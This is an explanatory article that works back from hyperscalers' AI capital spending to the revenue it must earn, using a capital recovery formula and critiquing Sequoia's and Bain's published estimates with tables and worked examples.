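# Working back from AI capital spending to required revenue and implied adoption

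## What it means to work back from spending to revenue

A company that builds an AI data center pays for it years before anyone knows what it will earn. Required revenue is the sales that would cover that spending, given assumptions about running costs, the life of the equipment and the return that investors want. Analysts at banks, consultancies and venture capital firms have repeatedly estimated it for the AI boom, and their answers range from a few hundred billion dollars a year to several trillion. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from analysts using the same name for different calculations.

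Two larger questions depend on estimating the required revenue correctly. One is how many people and firms would have to buy AI, and at what prices, to produce that revenue. The other is whether companies spending this much must expect AI to change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did.

### How much the companies are spending

Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on assets that last more than a year, which here means chips, buildings and power equipment. Most of it comes from the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that four of them (Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet) spent over $210 billion between July and September 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. The same four spent about $250 billion in all of 2024.

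In 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The total is $720–740 billion, up from roughly $640 billion at the start of the year. The companies have not yet given totals for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase.

The dollar figures for 2027 are therefore analysts' forecasts, and they cover different sets of companies. 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026) reported a note from the investment bank Jefferies that gave the consensus, roughly the average of analysts' forecasts, for the same four companies. Strategists at Goldman Sachs counted the five largest American hyperscalers and forecast about $100 billion more than the consensus, according to صحيفة الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027*.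 The credit rating agency S&P added Oracle and SpaceX to the four, according to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). The research firm TrendForce left out SpaceX and included four Chinese companies, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

The Columbia Business School economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) gives a total for 2025 in *Financing the AI Buildout*, counting Oracle with the four. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, gives totals for all three years from Visible Alpha, which collects analysts' forecasts, but doesn't list the companies included.

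| Companies counted | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft | – | $720–740 billion (company guidance) | $1.04 trillion (consensus) | Fitzgerald; 金融界 |
| The four and Oracle | over $400 billion | over $800 billion | – | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| Five largest US hyperscalers | – | – | $1.2 trillion (Goldman Sachs) | صحيفة الاقتصادية |
| The four, Oracle and SpaceX | – | – | over $1.3 trillion (S&P) | 界面新闻 |
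| The four, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | about $465 billion (worked back from the growth rate) | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion (TrendForce) | Telecompaper |
| No list given | $404 billion | $790 billion | $1.2 trillion (Visible Alpha) | Gerut |

Estimates of hyperscaler capex in 2027 can differ by almost half a trillion dollars, depending on which companies are included and who makes the forecast. Spending also may not rise on schedule. Christopher Wood, a strategist at Jefferies, thinks the race may peak in 2026 or at least pause, 金融界 reported.

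These totals measure AI spending only roughly, because they include spending that has little to do with AI and leave out some that does. Of Amazon's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, only $51.1 billion went to AWS, its cloud business. Meta owns a fifth of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion. Partners funded the rest, and Meta will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Meta's capital spending does include the principal it pays on finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases, so some of this cost may appear there later as the company pays rent. According to Fitzgerald, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, and almost none of that can be in its capital spending yet.

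How much this spending must earn has become a more pressing question because the companies are running out of spare cash to pay for it. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, fell by 70% in a year, to $62 billion over the twelve months to September. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculated that Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter equalled 121% of the cash from its operations. The company also sold shares and bonds. Amazon's free cash flow went from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over a year, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. JPMorgan expects hyperscalers to spend over $1.1 trillion in 2027 while their operations bring in a little over $900 billion, according to a summary of its June outlook by Estrada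 (2026), in *What bubble?*. Outside lenders or investors will have to supply the difference, and they will want it back with a return.

### Useful life, depreciation, margin and discount rate

Suppose a company buys $100 billion of AI chips. Four ideas from finance are enough to work out what the chips must earn.

An asset's useful life is the number of years it earns money. Accountants also use the phrase for the number of years over which they spread the asset's cost, and the two can differ. Alphabet generally spreads the cost of servers and networking equipment over six years, and that of data centers over seven to 40.

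Depreciation is the yearly charge that spreads an asset's cost over its expected life. Over six years, $100 billion of chips adds $16.7 billion a year to expenses. The company paid for the chips at the start, so no cash leaves when it books the charge. The charge rests on an estimate of how fast the asset wears out, and a wrong estimate overstates or understates profit without changing what the asset earns. In an extreme case described in *Depreciation* (2025), bitcoin miners spread the cost of their machines over five years, but better machines made the old ones uneconomic after about 16 months. At that point, nearly three quarters of the purchase price was still recorded as an asset.

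The right margin for this calculation is the operating cash margin, the share of revenue left after running costs but before depreciation, interest and tax. A data center that sells $46 billion of computing a year and spends $23 billion on electricity, staff, repairs and other running costs has a margin of 50%. Companies more often publish gross margin, the share left after the direct cost of providing the product, but a cloud company's direct costs usually include depreciation. Using a gross margin that already deducts depreciation counts the cost of the chips twice.

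The discount rate is the yearly return that investors require. An investor who wants 10% values $110 in a year, or $121 in two years, the same as $100 today. Later revenue is therefore worth less than the same amount of earlier revenue, and the investment succeeds only if it returns more than the $100 billion spent.

### The formula

These ideas combine into one line:

R = K × CRF(r, n) / m

R is the annual required revenue, K the investment and m the operating cash margin. CRF is the capital recovery factor, the share of the investment that must come back in cash every year to repay it, with the required return r, over a useful life of n years:

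CRF(r, n) = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

A bank uses the same factor to set the payment on a fixed-rate mortgage. If the chips bring in a constant amount of cash A at the end of each year for n years, those payments are worth A/(1 + r) + A/(1 + r)² + … + A/(1 + r)^n today. The sum simplifies to A × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r. For the investment to earn exactly the required return, this value must equal K, so A = K × CRF. Dividing A by the margin gives the required sales, since at a margin of 50% it takes two dollars of sales to leave one dollar of cash.

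For $100 billion of chips, a six-year life and a 10% return, the factor is 0.2296, so the chips must bring in about $23 billion of cash a year. In the first year, $10 billion of that goes to investors as their return and the remaining $13 billion repays part of the investment, leaving $87 billion outstanding. The return on $87 billion is $8.7 billion, so $14.3 billion goes to repayment in the second year, and the balance reaches zero by the end of the sixth. At a margin of 50%, generating $23 billion of cash requires about $46 billion of revenue.

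Changing one input at a time gives the following:

| Assumptions | Cash needed each year | Annual required revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Six years, 10% return, 50% margin | $23 billion | $46 billion |
| Three-year life | $40 billion | $80 billion |
| Margin of one third | $23 billion | $69 billion |
| 15% return | $26 billion | $53 billion |

Useful life and margin affect required revenue more than the required return does. The table halves the life but raises the return by only half, yet the ranking is the same when the changes are proportionate. Halving the margin to 25% doubles required revenue, halving the life multiplies it by 1.75, and doubling the return to 20% multiplies it by only 1.3. Raising the return from 10% to 12% adds less than $3 billion a year. The return matters less because six years is a short time. Of the $138 billion in cash that the chips must bring in over their life,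 $100 billion is the purchase price.

For buildings, by contrast, the required return matters more than the asset's life. Over 20 years, doubling the return from 10% to 20% raises the required revenue by 75%, while halving the life raises it by 39%. But buildings are the smaller part of the spending. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, roughly two thirds for computing equipment and one third for real estate and power. Alphabet's split in the third quarter was 65% servers and networking to 35% data centers. *The AI Infrastructure Buildout*, by the consultant Bajarin (2026), divides an expected $716 billion of hyperscaler spending in 2026 into $430 billion for computing hardware, $72 billion for networking and $214 billion for physical infrastructure, so about 70% goes to equipment. If a third of the $100 billion goes into buildings that last 20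 years, the required revenue drops from $46 billion to about $38 billion. A calculation that treats all capital spending as chips therefore overstates the required revenue by about a fifth.

The formula makes other simplifications, but most of them make the required revenue too low. It assumes that the first revenue arrives within a year of the payment. If construction delays revenue by another year, the requirement rises by a tenth, to about $50 billion. The formula also assumes that revenue stays level, although old chips may have to compete with better ones. If revenue fell by 20% every year, the chips would need to earn $70 billion in their first year to give investors the same return. The formula also leaves out tax, which would raise the requirement further. Finally, it gives the chips no resale value, so the requirement would be somewhat lower if they could still be sold after six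 years.

### Three quantities that headlines confuse

Suppose now that the company buys $100 billion of chips every year. "The revenue it needs" could mean three things.

They could mean lifetime required revenue, the total sales that one year's spending must bring in before the chips wear out. That is six years at $46 billion, or about $276 billion. Comparing this six-year total with a single year's sales makes the shortfall look far too big.

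They could mean the annual revenue that would pay for everything built so far. This is $46 billion a year with one year's purchases installed and $92 billion with two. It levels off at $276 billion a year after six years, when each new batch of chips replaces one that has worn out. The lifetime figure is also $276 billion, because one batch in use for six years needs as much revenue as six batches in use for one year, so the two are easy to confuse. But the company needs $276 billion a year only once it has kept buying for six years.

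Capital spending by the five hyperscalers adds up to $2.3 trillion over three years: over $400 billion in 2025, over $800 billion in 2026 and a consensus forecast of $1.1 trillion in 2027. If all of it went into chips like those in the example, the companies would need nearly $1.1 trillion of revenue a year by 2028 to pay for it. If a third went into buildings with a 20-year life, they would need about $880 billion. Both figures are too high to the extent that the money went into ordinary cloud computing or warehouses.

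Or they could mean the total revenue at which a company could keep up its spending indefinitely. This calculation uses a ratio of spending to sales, with no chip life or discount rate. If a healthy company can put a quarter of its sales into capital spending year after year, then $100 billion of spending requires $400 billion of sales. The figure is larger because those sales have to cover salaries, research and everything else the company does as well as the chips.

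The best-known estimates measure different things. The venture capital firm Sequoia's "$600 billion question" of 2024 is a lifetime revenue total, calculated by doubling a year's chip sales twice. JPMorgan's $650 billion is the annual revenue that would give a 10% return on what the industry is building. The consultancy Bain's $2 trillion for 2030 assumes four dollars of revenue per dollar of capital spending. The first two numbers are close but have different units. *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So*, a post on the investor blog anomalyinvestments, puts JPMorgan's and Bain's figures side by side and calls Bain's "starker still", as though it were a gloomier answer to the same question.

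All three quantities are conditions for the spending to pay off, not predictions of whether it will. Revenue can fall short of the required amount without investors losing money. If the $100 billion of chips brought in $40 billion a year instead of $46 billion, investors would earn about 5.5% instead of 10%. At $33 billion they would only get their money back, and below that they would lose some of it. Forecasting revenue requires evidence about customers. Amazon's management made such a forecast in October 2026, when it told investors that AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach a trillion dollars of revenue within five to ten years. Someone could dispute that forecast by arguing about demand, prices and competitors without changing the required revenue given by R = K × CRF(r, n) / m.

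## Sequoia's estimate: two doublings of a year's chip sales

David Cahn, a partner at Sequoia, was one of the first people to calculate what the AI boom would have to earn. His method starts from the sales of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, which are mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs. It has three steps:

1. Take Nvidia's run-rate data center revenue, which is a quarter's sales, or forecast sales, scaled up to a full year.
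2. Double it, because chips are about half the cost of a data center.
3. Double it again, to leave a margin of 50% for the companies that sell AI to customers.

In *AI's $200B Question* (September 2023), Cahn expected Nvidia's annual run-rate to reach $50 billion by the end of the year. Doubling that twice gave $200 billion in required revenue. He correctly called the $50 billion conservative. Nvidia's *Investor Presentation Q3 FY24* (2023) gives data center revenue of $14.5 billion for the quarter to October, or $58 billion a year, which would have raised the estimate to $232 billion.

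Cahn has updated the figure three times. Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question* tripled it to $600 billion in June 2024. A year later, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* raised it to $840 billion, on the assumption that Nvidia would reach about $210 billion by the end of 2025. In July 2026, *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) raised it to $1.5 trillion.

| Date | Nvidia's run-rate data center revenue | After the first doubling | After the second doubling |
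|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| June 2024 | $150 billion (a quarter of the result) | $300 billion | $600 billion |
| June 2025 | $210 billion | $420 billion | $840 billion |
| July 2026 | $375 billion (a quarter of the result) | $750 billion | $1.5 trillion |

The multiplier is always four, so the whole increase comes from Nvidia's sales, and anyone can update the estimate. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026. That is $430 billion at an annual rate, and multiplying it by four gives required revenue of $1.72 trillion.

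Cahn prefers to use the forecast for the year's last quarter. Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion for that quarter, and data centers bring in about 93% of its revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). But the quarter includes an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). With an adjustment for that week, the method gives about $1.8 trillion. Multiplying the quarter by four without the adjustment would add almost $140 billion.

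In July 2026 Cahn also reached $1.5 trillion without using chip sales. He started with hyperscalers' data center spending for the year, which most forecasts put at about $750 billion, and doubled it to account for the margin.

### What each doubling pays for

The multiplier has stayed at four, but Cahn has changed what it covers. In 2023 he attributed the first doubling to energy, saying that each dollar spent on a GPU would require roughly another dollar of energy to run it. Guido Appenzeller, an investor at the rival venture capital firm a16z, thought this was far too high. He estimated that a dollar of hardware uses about 15 cents of electricity over five years, according to Ben's Bites' *a16z investor*. At that rate, $50 billion of chips would need $7.5 billion of electricity, and doubling the sum for the margin would give $115 billion instead of $200 billion.

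In the 2024 essay for Sequoia Capital, Cahn described the first doubling as the total cost of ownership, with GPUs making up half and the other half including energy, buildings and backup generators. He said in a footnote that he had used "energy" as shorthand for all the non-GPU costs, and that Nvidia had given the same ratio in a presentation to analysts in October 2023. This explanation answers Appenzeller's objection to the size of the doubling. However, the total mixes one-time costs, such as buildings, with costs that continue for as long as the chips run.

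In the 2026 version, the first doubling covers only capital spending, so electricity, repairs and staff must come out of the second. In 2023 and 2024, the 50% margin in the second doubling went to the company that rents the chips and sells a product made with them. Cahn noted in 2023 that this left no margin for the cloud company that owns the chips. In the 2026 version, the cloud company and the AI product company share that margin.

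Of the $1.5 trillion, $750 billion pays for the data centers. The other $750 billion has to pay for electricity, repairs, both companies' staff and research, and any profit either makes. Adding electricity to the first doubling at Appenzeller's rate would raise the total by only about $110 billion. Giving the cloud company a separate 50% margin would raise the total to $3 trillion.

### Lifetime revenue mistaken for annual revenue

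In 2023, Cahn described the figure as "lifetime revenue" for each year of GPU spending, and the 2026 update repeats that it is a lifetime requirement for a single year's capital spending.

Press accounts have often turned the $600 billion into an annual requirement. Tom's Hardware's *AI industry needs to earn $600 billion per year* makes this mistake in its headline, and Dubach, in *AI Capex Arms Race*, still wrote of "$600 billion in annual revenue" in 2026. If the chips last six years, $600 billion is $100 billion a year, so this reading makes the requirement six times too large. Fernholz, in *Can AI Answer the $3 Trillion Question?*, mistakenly described the $1.5 trillion as spending on infrastructure in 2026, which is twice what Cahn thinks companies are spending.

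The $600 billion in Cahn's 2024 essay is easy to read as an annual figure because he left out the word "lifetime" and compared the amount with what companies might earn in one year. That reading would be right if companies had already been buying chips at the 2024 rate for six years, but in June 2024 they had only just reached that rate.

Each figure covers a different year's purchases, so they can be added together. The four total $3.14 trillion, and Cahn estimates that everything built since the launch of ChatGPT requires roughly $3 trillion in lifetime revenue. He notes that the sum should strictly use sales over the past twelve months rather than run-rates, which are higher when sales are growing. Spread over six years, $3 trillion is $500 billion a year.

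### Adding a return on capital

Cahn's estimate fits the general formula, R = K × CRF(r, n) / m, with the required return r set to zero. Investors then want back only what they put in, so CRF(r, n), the share they need each year, is 1/n. With $750 billion of investment and a 50% margin, lifetime revenue is $750 billion / 0.5 = $1.5 trillion. This total doesn't depend on how long the chips last, so Cahn doesn't have to assume a useful life. A shorter life does raise the revenue required each year, from $250 billion over six years to $500 billion over three.

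Suppose instead that investors want a 10% annual return and the assets last six years. The $750 billion must then bring in $172 billion of cash a year, which requires $344 billion of revenue. Over six years that is $2.07 trillion, 38% more than Cahn's figure. The same adjustment raises the $3 trillion since ChatGPT to about $4.1 trillion, or $690 billion a year.

This comparison treats Cahn's 50% as an operating cash margin. If running costs were less than half of revenue, the $1.5 trillion would already include some return. Investors would earn about 5.5% if running costs were 40% of revenue, and 10% if they were 31%. Cahn doesn't say what share he expects, so his figure may include a modest return, but his method doesn't ensure one.

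### The "hole" in AI revenue

In 2023 Cahn also estimated how much of the $200 billion was missing. He assumed $10 billion of AI revenue each for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple, and $5 billion each for Oracle, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, X and Tesla. OpenAI was reportedly earning $1 billion. These add up to $71 billion, and Cahn called the remainder a hole of more than $125 billion.

In 2024 he kept the same assumptions for the large companies, although OpenAI's revenue had risen to $3.4 billion. He added a few more companies and concluded that the revenue shortfall had grown to $500 billion, which implies that all the companies together would earn about $100 billion.

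Almost none of this was revenue that companies had reported. Microsoft had said that it expected $10 billion, but Cahn called the figures "dummy assumptions" and meant them to be generous. In 2025 he wrote in the essay on AI labs for Sequoia Capital that his estimates for the big technology companies had probably been too high. (The largest new source of revenue turned out to be a company missing from both lists, Anthropic, whose rumored run-rate had reached $60 billion by July 2026.)

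The subtraction is flawed because it takes one year's revenue from a lifetime requirement. Spread over six years, the $200 billion for 2023 was about $33 billion a year, less than half of the $71 billion in annual revenue that Cahn assumed, so on his own generous assumptions there was no shortfall yet. The 2023 and 2024 requirements together come to $133 billion a year, which leaves a shortfall of about $33 billion a year instead of $500 billion.

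Cahn described a hole "for each year of CapEx at today's levels", which could be read more defensibly as the annual shortfall several years later if neither spending nor revenue had grown. Both have grown enormously, so neither the $125 billion nor the $500 billion is a shortfall that anyone could have observed.

Appenzeller also objected that Cahn was looking for the revenue in the wrong place. Companies spend over $200 billion a year on networking equipment, but nobody expects to find $800 billion of "networking software" revenue. Google, for example, uses its networks to sell advertisements, and the revenue is counted as advertising. As Ben's Bites reported the argument, AI would similarly become part of every product that contains software, and the world could easily absorb $50 billion of GPUs within $5 trillion of annual spending on information technology.

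This is a good reason not to count only products sold as AI. It doesn't reduce the amount required, because Google still has to earn more from advertising than it would have earned without the chips. In 2023 that amount was $33 billion a year, less than 1% of $5 trillion. It would now take $690 billion a year to cover all the spending since ChatGPT's release with a 10% return. That is about 14% of $5 trillion, which would be much easier to notice in the total.

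### Railroads and pricing power

Some critics of the 2023 essay compared GPUs to railroads. Once the tracks exist, they argued, the trains will come, and so will new farm exports, malls and amusement parks that depend on them. On this view, low early revenue is weak evidence that building a network was a mistake.

In the 2024 essay for Sequoia Capital, Cahn agreed with much of this but doubted that GPU owners could charge as railroads did. Only so many tracks fit between San Francisco and Los Angeles, so their owner has something close to a monopoly. GPU computing is becoming a commodity rented by the hour, and new companies keep entering the business. Cahn argued that when fixed costs are high and serving one more customer costs little, competition almost always pushes prices down to the cost of serving that customer, as it has for airlines.

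For a data center, that cost is mostly electricity. Once a company has bought its chips, renting them out for slightly more than the electricity costs is better than leaving them idle. If Appenzeller is right that electricity costs 15 cents per dollar of hardware, and ignoring other running costs, prices could fall to about an eighth of the full cost before owners would do better to switch the chips off. At that price the revenue would repay none of the $750 billion. Owners couldn't make up the shortfall with more customers if their chips were already in use all day.

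This is a strong answer to the railroad argument, which is about whether people will use what companies build. They could use every GPU in the world without producing the required revenue. Cahn expected the losses to fall mainly on investors, while startups would benefit from cheap computing. (Sequoia invests in such startups, so it has reason to welcome this outcome.)

Cahn added to the comparison that many people who invested in railroads lost their money, even though the railroads were useful, and that chips, unlike tracks, face competition from much better versions within a few years. Nvidia had announced the B100, a chip with 2.5 times the performance of its predecessor for 25% more money, which would halve the cost of a given amount of computing. A year later, in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, Cahn called the argument for stockpiling computing power "tenuous at best" because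 chips lose value.

Whether prices fall that far depends on how many companies compete. In another 2024 essay, Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, Cahn described the cloud companies as a "ruthless oligopoly" defending a market worth $250 billion a year. That fits his argument about prices only if these companies' hold on ordinary cloud computing doesn't extend to GPUs. They also have a reason to buy chips that might not pay for themselves, because they could lose existing customers if they fell behind in AI.

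Nvidia's recent sales suggest that more companies are competing to rent out computing. Its sales to AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises almost tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer. Their share of its data center revenue rose from about 31% to 44%. Some of these customers use the chips themselves instead of renting them out, so these figures overstate the competition. The newsletter that carried Fernholz's article in July also summarized a TechCrunch report that GPU prices were falling as the supply of computing broadened. This supports Cahn's prediction about the direction of prices, though a fall in price is still far from a price that covers only electricity.

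### Why chip sales now understate the requirement

In the July 2026 update, Cahn warned that estimates based on Nvidia's sales would increasingly understate the required revenue, for two reasons. First, companies are buying more chips from other sources, including Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and other chips designed for particular tasks. If Google shifted $10 billion of orders from Nvidia to TPUs, the required revenue under Cahn's method would fall by $40 billion, even though Google had spent just as much. Second, memory and construction have become much more expensive, so a data center now costs more for each dollar of Nvidia chips in it, and doubling Nvidia's sales no longer covers the total cost.

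The latest figures support the warning. secwatch.observer lists $60.1 billion of Nvidia's quarterly sales under hyperscale customers. The four largest hyperscalers had over $210 billion of capital spending in roughly the same quarter, or about $182 billion excluding Amazon's spending outside its cloud business. The lower figure works out to about three dollars of capital spending for every dollar of Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers, whereas the method assumes two.

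Cahn's cross-check didn't reveal this gap because its two sides cover different buyers. The $375 billion of chip sales includes Nvidia's sales to smaller clouds and other companies, while the $750 billion of capital spending leaves those buyers out. The hyperscalers spend more than twice what they pay Nvidia, but omitting the other buyers' spending roughly offsets the excess.

Counting all buyers' capital spending gives a higher lifetime required revenue than the $1.72 trillion implied by Nvidia's sales alone in the same quarter. If buyers other than the hyperscalers spend two dollars in total for every dollar of Nvidia chips, as Cahn assumes, their $47.5 billion of chip purchases implies $95 billion of capital spending a quarter. Adding the hyperscalers' $182 billion and multiplying by four gives $1.1 trillion a year, and doubling that to allow for the margin gives $2.2 trillion. This somewhat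 overstates the revenue AI needs, because hyperscalers still spend part of their money on ordinary cloud computing.

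## Bain's estimate: four dollars of revenue per dollar of capital spending

Bain starts from the computing power that AI might need several years from now, estimates the annual cost of building it, and multiplies that cost by four to get the required revenue. Cahn starts from chips that companies have already bought and also multiplies by four, but his calculation requires only two dollars of lifetime revenue per dollar of capital spending, while Bain's requires four dollars in the year of the spending.

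### The 2025 calculation

The first version of this calculation appeared in Bain's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025), a chapter of its annual technology report. Bain projected that AI would need 200 gigawatts of computing capacity worldwide by 2030, half of it in the United States, and that building it would cost about $500 billion a year. It estimated the revenue needed to support that spending from "sustainable ratios of capex to revenue for cloud service providers". Bain didn't say which providers or years the ratios came from, but it calculated that $500 billion of annual spending would require $2 trillion of annual revenue, which puts capital spending at 25% of revenue.

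The evidence for rising demand is a chart of the computing used to train well-known AI models, from AlexNet in 2012 to Google's Gemini Ultra, with data from the research group Epoch AI. Training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, while under Moore's law chips become twice as efficient every two years. Bain described the first rate as more than twice the second, which understates the gap, because 4.5-fold growth is more than two doublings a year, against half a doubling for chips. If both trends continue, better chips won't be enough to meet demand, and companies will have to build more data centers and find more electricity. In Bain's press release, *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025), David Crawford, the chairman of Bain's technology practice, made the projection conditional with the words "if the current scaling laws hold".

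Bain's $500 billion a year looks low for 200 gigawatts of capacity. Over five years it totals $2.5 trillion, or $12.5 billion per gigawatt. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, of which only a third is for real estate and power. Bain's amount would therefore roughly cover the buildings and power, with nothing left for chips. The chapter's opening summary could also mean that the $500 billion covers only the 100 gigawatts in the United States, but that would still be $25 billion per gigawatt, well below Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate.

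### Where the $2 trillion might come from

Bain then looked for the money in budgets that companies already have. The breakdown comes from Crawford, Hoecker and Aulanier (2025), in *Technology Report 2025*:

| Source | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Moving all on-premise IT (computers that companies run themselves) to the cloud | about $430 billion |
| Savings of 20% on sales, marketing and customer support | about $510 billion |
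| Savings of 20% on research and development | about $270 billion |
| Still missing | about $800 billion |

Bain described companies as reinvesting these savings in "capital spending on new data centers", yet it subtracted the savings from required revenue. If companies spent $1.2 trillion a year on construction, they would pay for the $500 billion of data centers more than twice over and there would be no gap. The subtraction makes sense only if they spend the money on cloud and AI services.

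In that case, customers spend everything AI saves them on AI. A company that cuts its sales costs by $100 million and pays $100 million for the AI is no better off. If customers kept half of the savings, the savings would supply $390 billion of revenue instead of $780 billion, and the gap would grow to about $1.2 trillion.

The $430 billion from on-premise IT is also doubtful because payroll systems and databases still need servers after they move to the cloud. At Bain's ratio, $430 billion of cloud revenue corresponds to about $108 billion of capital spending on ordinary computing, so little or none of that revenue is available to pay for AI. Without it, and with customers keeping half of their savings, the gap would be $1.6 trillion.

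Other choices make the gap too large. Bain counted savings in only four business functions, and left out consumer subscriptions, advertising and any AI products or services that don't exist yet. The Bain press release attributes the funds to companies in the United States, although the 200 gigawatts are worldwide. If the amounts are only American, similar savings elsewhere would fill some of the gap. The $800 billion gap could easily have been several hundred billion dollars larger or smaller.

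### The 2026 update

A year later Bain tripled the requirement in *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* (Quinn, 2026).

| | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target year | 2030 | 2031 |
| Capital spending per year | about $500 billion | up to $1.5 trillion |
| Revenue per dollar of spending | $4 | $4 |
| Required revenue per year | $2 trillion | $6 trillion |
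| Revenue that Bain could identify | about $1.2 trillion | $1.2–1.8 trillion |
| Still missing | about $800 billion | $4.2–4.8 trillion |

The ratio stayed at four, so the whole increase comes from higher projected spending, partly because Bain now counts more kinds of spending. According to *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031* (Dina, 2026), the $1.5 trillion includes new construction and upgrades to chips, memory and networking equipment in data centers that are already running. The 2025 figure was for building new data centers.

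The cost of each gigawatt seems to matter more. Dina reported that Bain's data center model projects $5–6.5 trillion of spending on nearly 150 gigawatts of new capacity by 2030. That is $33–43 billion per gigawatt, about three times what the 2025 figures imply and in line with Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the original 200 gigawatts would have cost $8.2 trillion, or more than $1.6 trillion a year over five years. Most of the tripling in Bain's projection therefore looks like a correction to the price per gigawatt rather than an expectation of three times as much computing capacity.

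Bain expected Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle to spend $780 billion in 2026, nearly five times as much as three years earlier. Not all of that is for AI, but the total is well above Bain's earlier projection of $500 billion for 2030.

For the trend itself, Bain now pointed to Epoch AI data showing that the largest data centers double in size and cost every 12 to 16 months. 金融界's *贝恩最新研究：AI基建狂潮须6万亿美元年收入托底* (2026) reported Bain's projections that the leading sites are approaching one gigawatt, many will be close to two in 2027, and the largest could reach nine by the end of 2030. Going from one gigawatt to nine in a little over four years means doubling about every 16 months, the slow end of that range.

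Bain's list of revenue sources is also different. It replaced the savings that customers might reinvest with estimates of what AI companies could sell:

| Source | Revenue per year by 2031 |
|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions and advertising | $200–400 billion |
| Business uses: software development, sales, marketing, customer service, IT | $1–1.4 trillion |
| Chatbots that carry advertising and replace much of web search | $100–200 billion or more |
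| Self-driving cars, trucks and drones, and other industrial automation | about $400 billion |
| Physical AI: robots, simulations and digital copies of factories | about $900 billion |
| New products | about $3 trillion |

Only the first two rows make up the $1.2–1.8 trillion from uses that Bain can identify today. The next three are less certain. Google is one of the largest builders of data centers and already earns the search advertising revenue that chatbots would replace, so some of that revenue would only move among the companies doing the spending. The $900 billion for physical AI assumes that research and manufacturing costs fall by 10% in industries such as cars, electronics and aerospace. This figure counts all of the customers' savings as revenue for AI suppliers, the same assumption that made the 2025 list too generous.

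The last row, about $3 trillion, is half of the total. Bain got it by subtracting the other rows from $6 trillion. Its examples include drugs for rare diseases, mental health support, better batteries and fusion energy, but it didn't add up what these might earn. If the required revenue were $5 trillion, the row would be about $2 trillion with the same examples.

Bain presents all this as a challenge that the industry can meet. Crawford said that funding the buildout would take about one extra percentage point of world economic growth a year. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Bain & Company Brainstorms Where The AI Revenue’s Gonna Come From*, thought Bain's conclusions were not far from "this is insane lol". He noted that the research firm Gartner expects the whole world to spend just under $6.4 trillion on information technology in 2026, including devices, software and services. (Bain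 advises companies on how to adopt AI, so it has some reason to stress how much they still have to do.)

### What a ratio of four assumes

Bain's method has no explicit margin, chip life or required return, but the general formula, R = K × CRF(r, n) / m, shows which values would produce a ratio of four. K has to include every purchase that is still in use, so it depends on how fast spending has grown. If a company spends I this year and its spending has been growing at a rate g, then:

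R / I = S × CRF(r, n) / m

S = 1 + 1/(1 + g) + 1/(1 + g)² + … + 1/(1 + g)^(n−1)

S is the amount of equipment still in use, measured in years of spending at the current rate. With constant spending and a six-year life, S is 6. At a 10% return, the capital recovery factor is 0.2296, so the company needs 6 × 0.2296 = $1.38 of cash for every dollar it spends this year. If that takes $4 of revenue, the operating cash margin is 1.38 / 4, or about 34%. At a 50% margin, the company needs about $2.80 of revenue.

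Growth lowers the ratio because most of the older equipment dates from years when the company bought less. If spending grows by 30% a year, a company that spends $1 this year spent 77 cents last year, 59 cents the year before, and 27 cents five years ago. The six purchases add up to about $3.40 instead of $6, and the required revenue at a 50% margin falls to about $1.60.

| Growth in spending per year | Equipment in use per dollar of this year's spending | Required revenue per dollar at a 50% margin | Margin that gives a ratio of four |
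|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $6.00 | $2.80 | 34% |
| 14% | $4.40 | $2.00 | 25% |
| 30% | $3.40 | $1.60 | 20% |
| 70% | $2.30 | $1.10 | 13% |

The 14% row uses the growth rate that would take the five hyperscalers' capital spending from $780 billion in 2026 to Bain's $1.5 trillion in 2031. At that growth rate and a 50% margin, the companies would need about $3 trillion of revenue in 2031, half of what Bain calculated. The 70% row uses roughly the rate at which their spending grew over the past three years.

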